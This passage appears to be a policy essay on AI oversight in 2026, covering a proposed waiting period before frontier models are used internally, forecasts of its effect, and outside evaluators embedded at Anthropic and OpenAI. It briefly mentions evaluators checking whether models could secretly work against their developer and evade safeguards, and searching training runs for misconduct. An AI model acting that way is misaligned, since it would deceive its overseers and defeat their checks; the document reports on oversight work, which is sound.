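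In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that would include required testing, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), he has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. The wait is mainly meant to slow the cycle in which AI models help build their successors.

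Gould and Bostock doubt that the wait would slow the cycle much, because researchers would carry on with the best AI model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, they found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Amodei had written of gaining an extra year or two, far more than either result. The figures depend on the assumptions of one speculative model, but the reason for expecting a small effect is convincing.

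A 14-day period is much more useful for testing than Anthropic's earlier 24-hour window. To find a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 half-hour sessions, Anthropic would have to run about 450 sessions at a time, rather than 6,250. Staff would also have time to investigate a strange result and write a new test for it. But the commitment covers only use in AI research, while annawang's rule would cover everything staff do with the model except safety testing.

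Two other arguments concern the gap between companies' internal models and those available to the public. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Project article, opposes delaying a release for tests unless the developer also delays further development and internal use. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. He calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. His rule would be easy to check, but it would reward a company for releasing a model early. For a model with dangerous cyber abilities, a period of restricted use is much safer than a quick public release.

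### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A developer that runs its own tests on its own schedule can also overlook or play down the results. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. There was a small precedent in August, when three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the July incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text noted.

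Anthropic's arrangement gives some outside evaluators more freedom. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

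OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations with narrower tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample relevant checkpoints, read transcripts and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within that run.
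- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. It will have access to selected checkpoints and training data, and to records of how staff intervened in training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
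- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo considers this right to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement.

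The most detailed account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought for six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

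Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a test may well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

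Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the subjects they will study, but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. His assessment seems fair, though METR and Apollo will see checkpoints and training records that outside testers have rarely been able to study, and they need these to investigate problems that arise before the final checkpoint.

The restrictions on publication matter most for models that OpenAI never releases. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it is not allowed to publish results about it. The public will therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of that model, and no release will trigger a further test.
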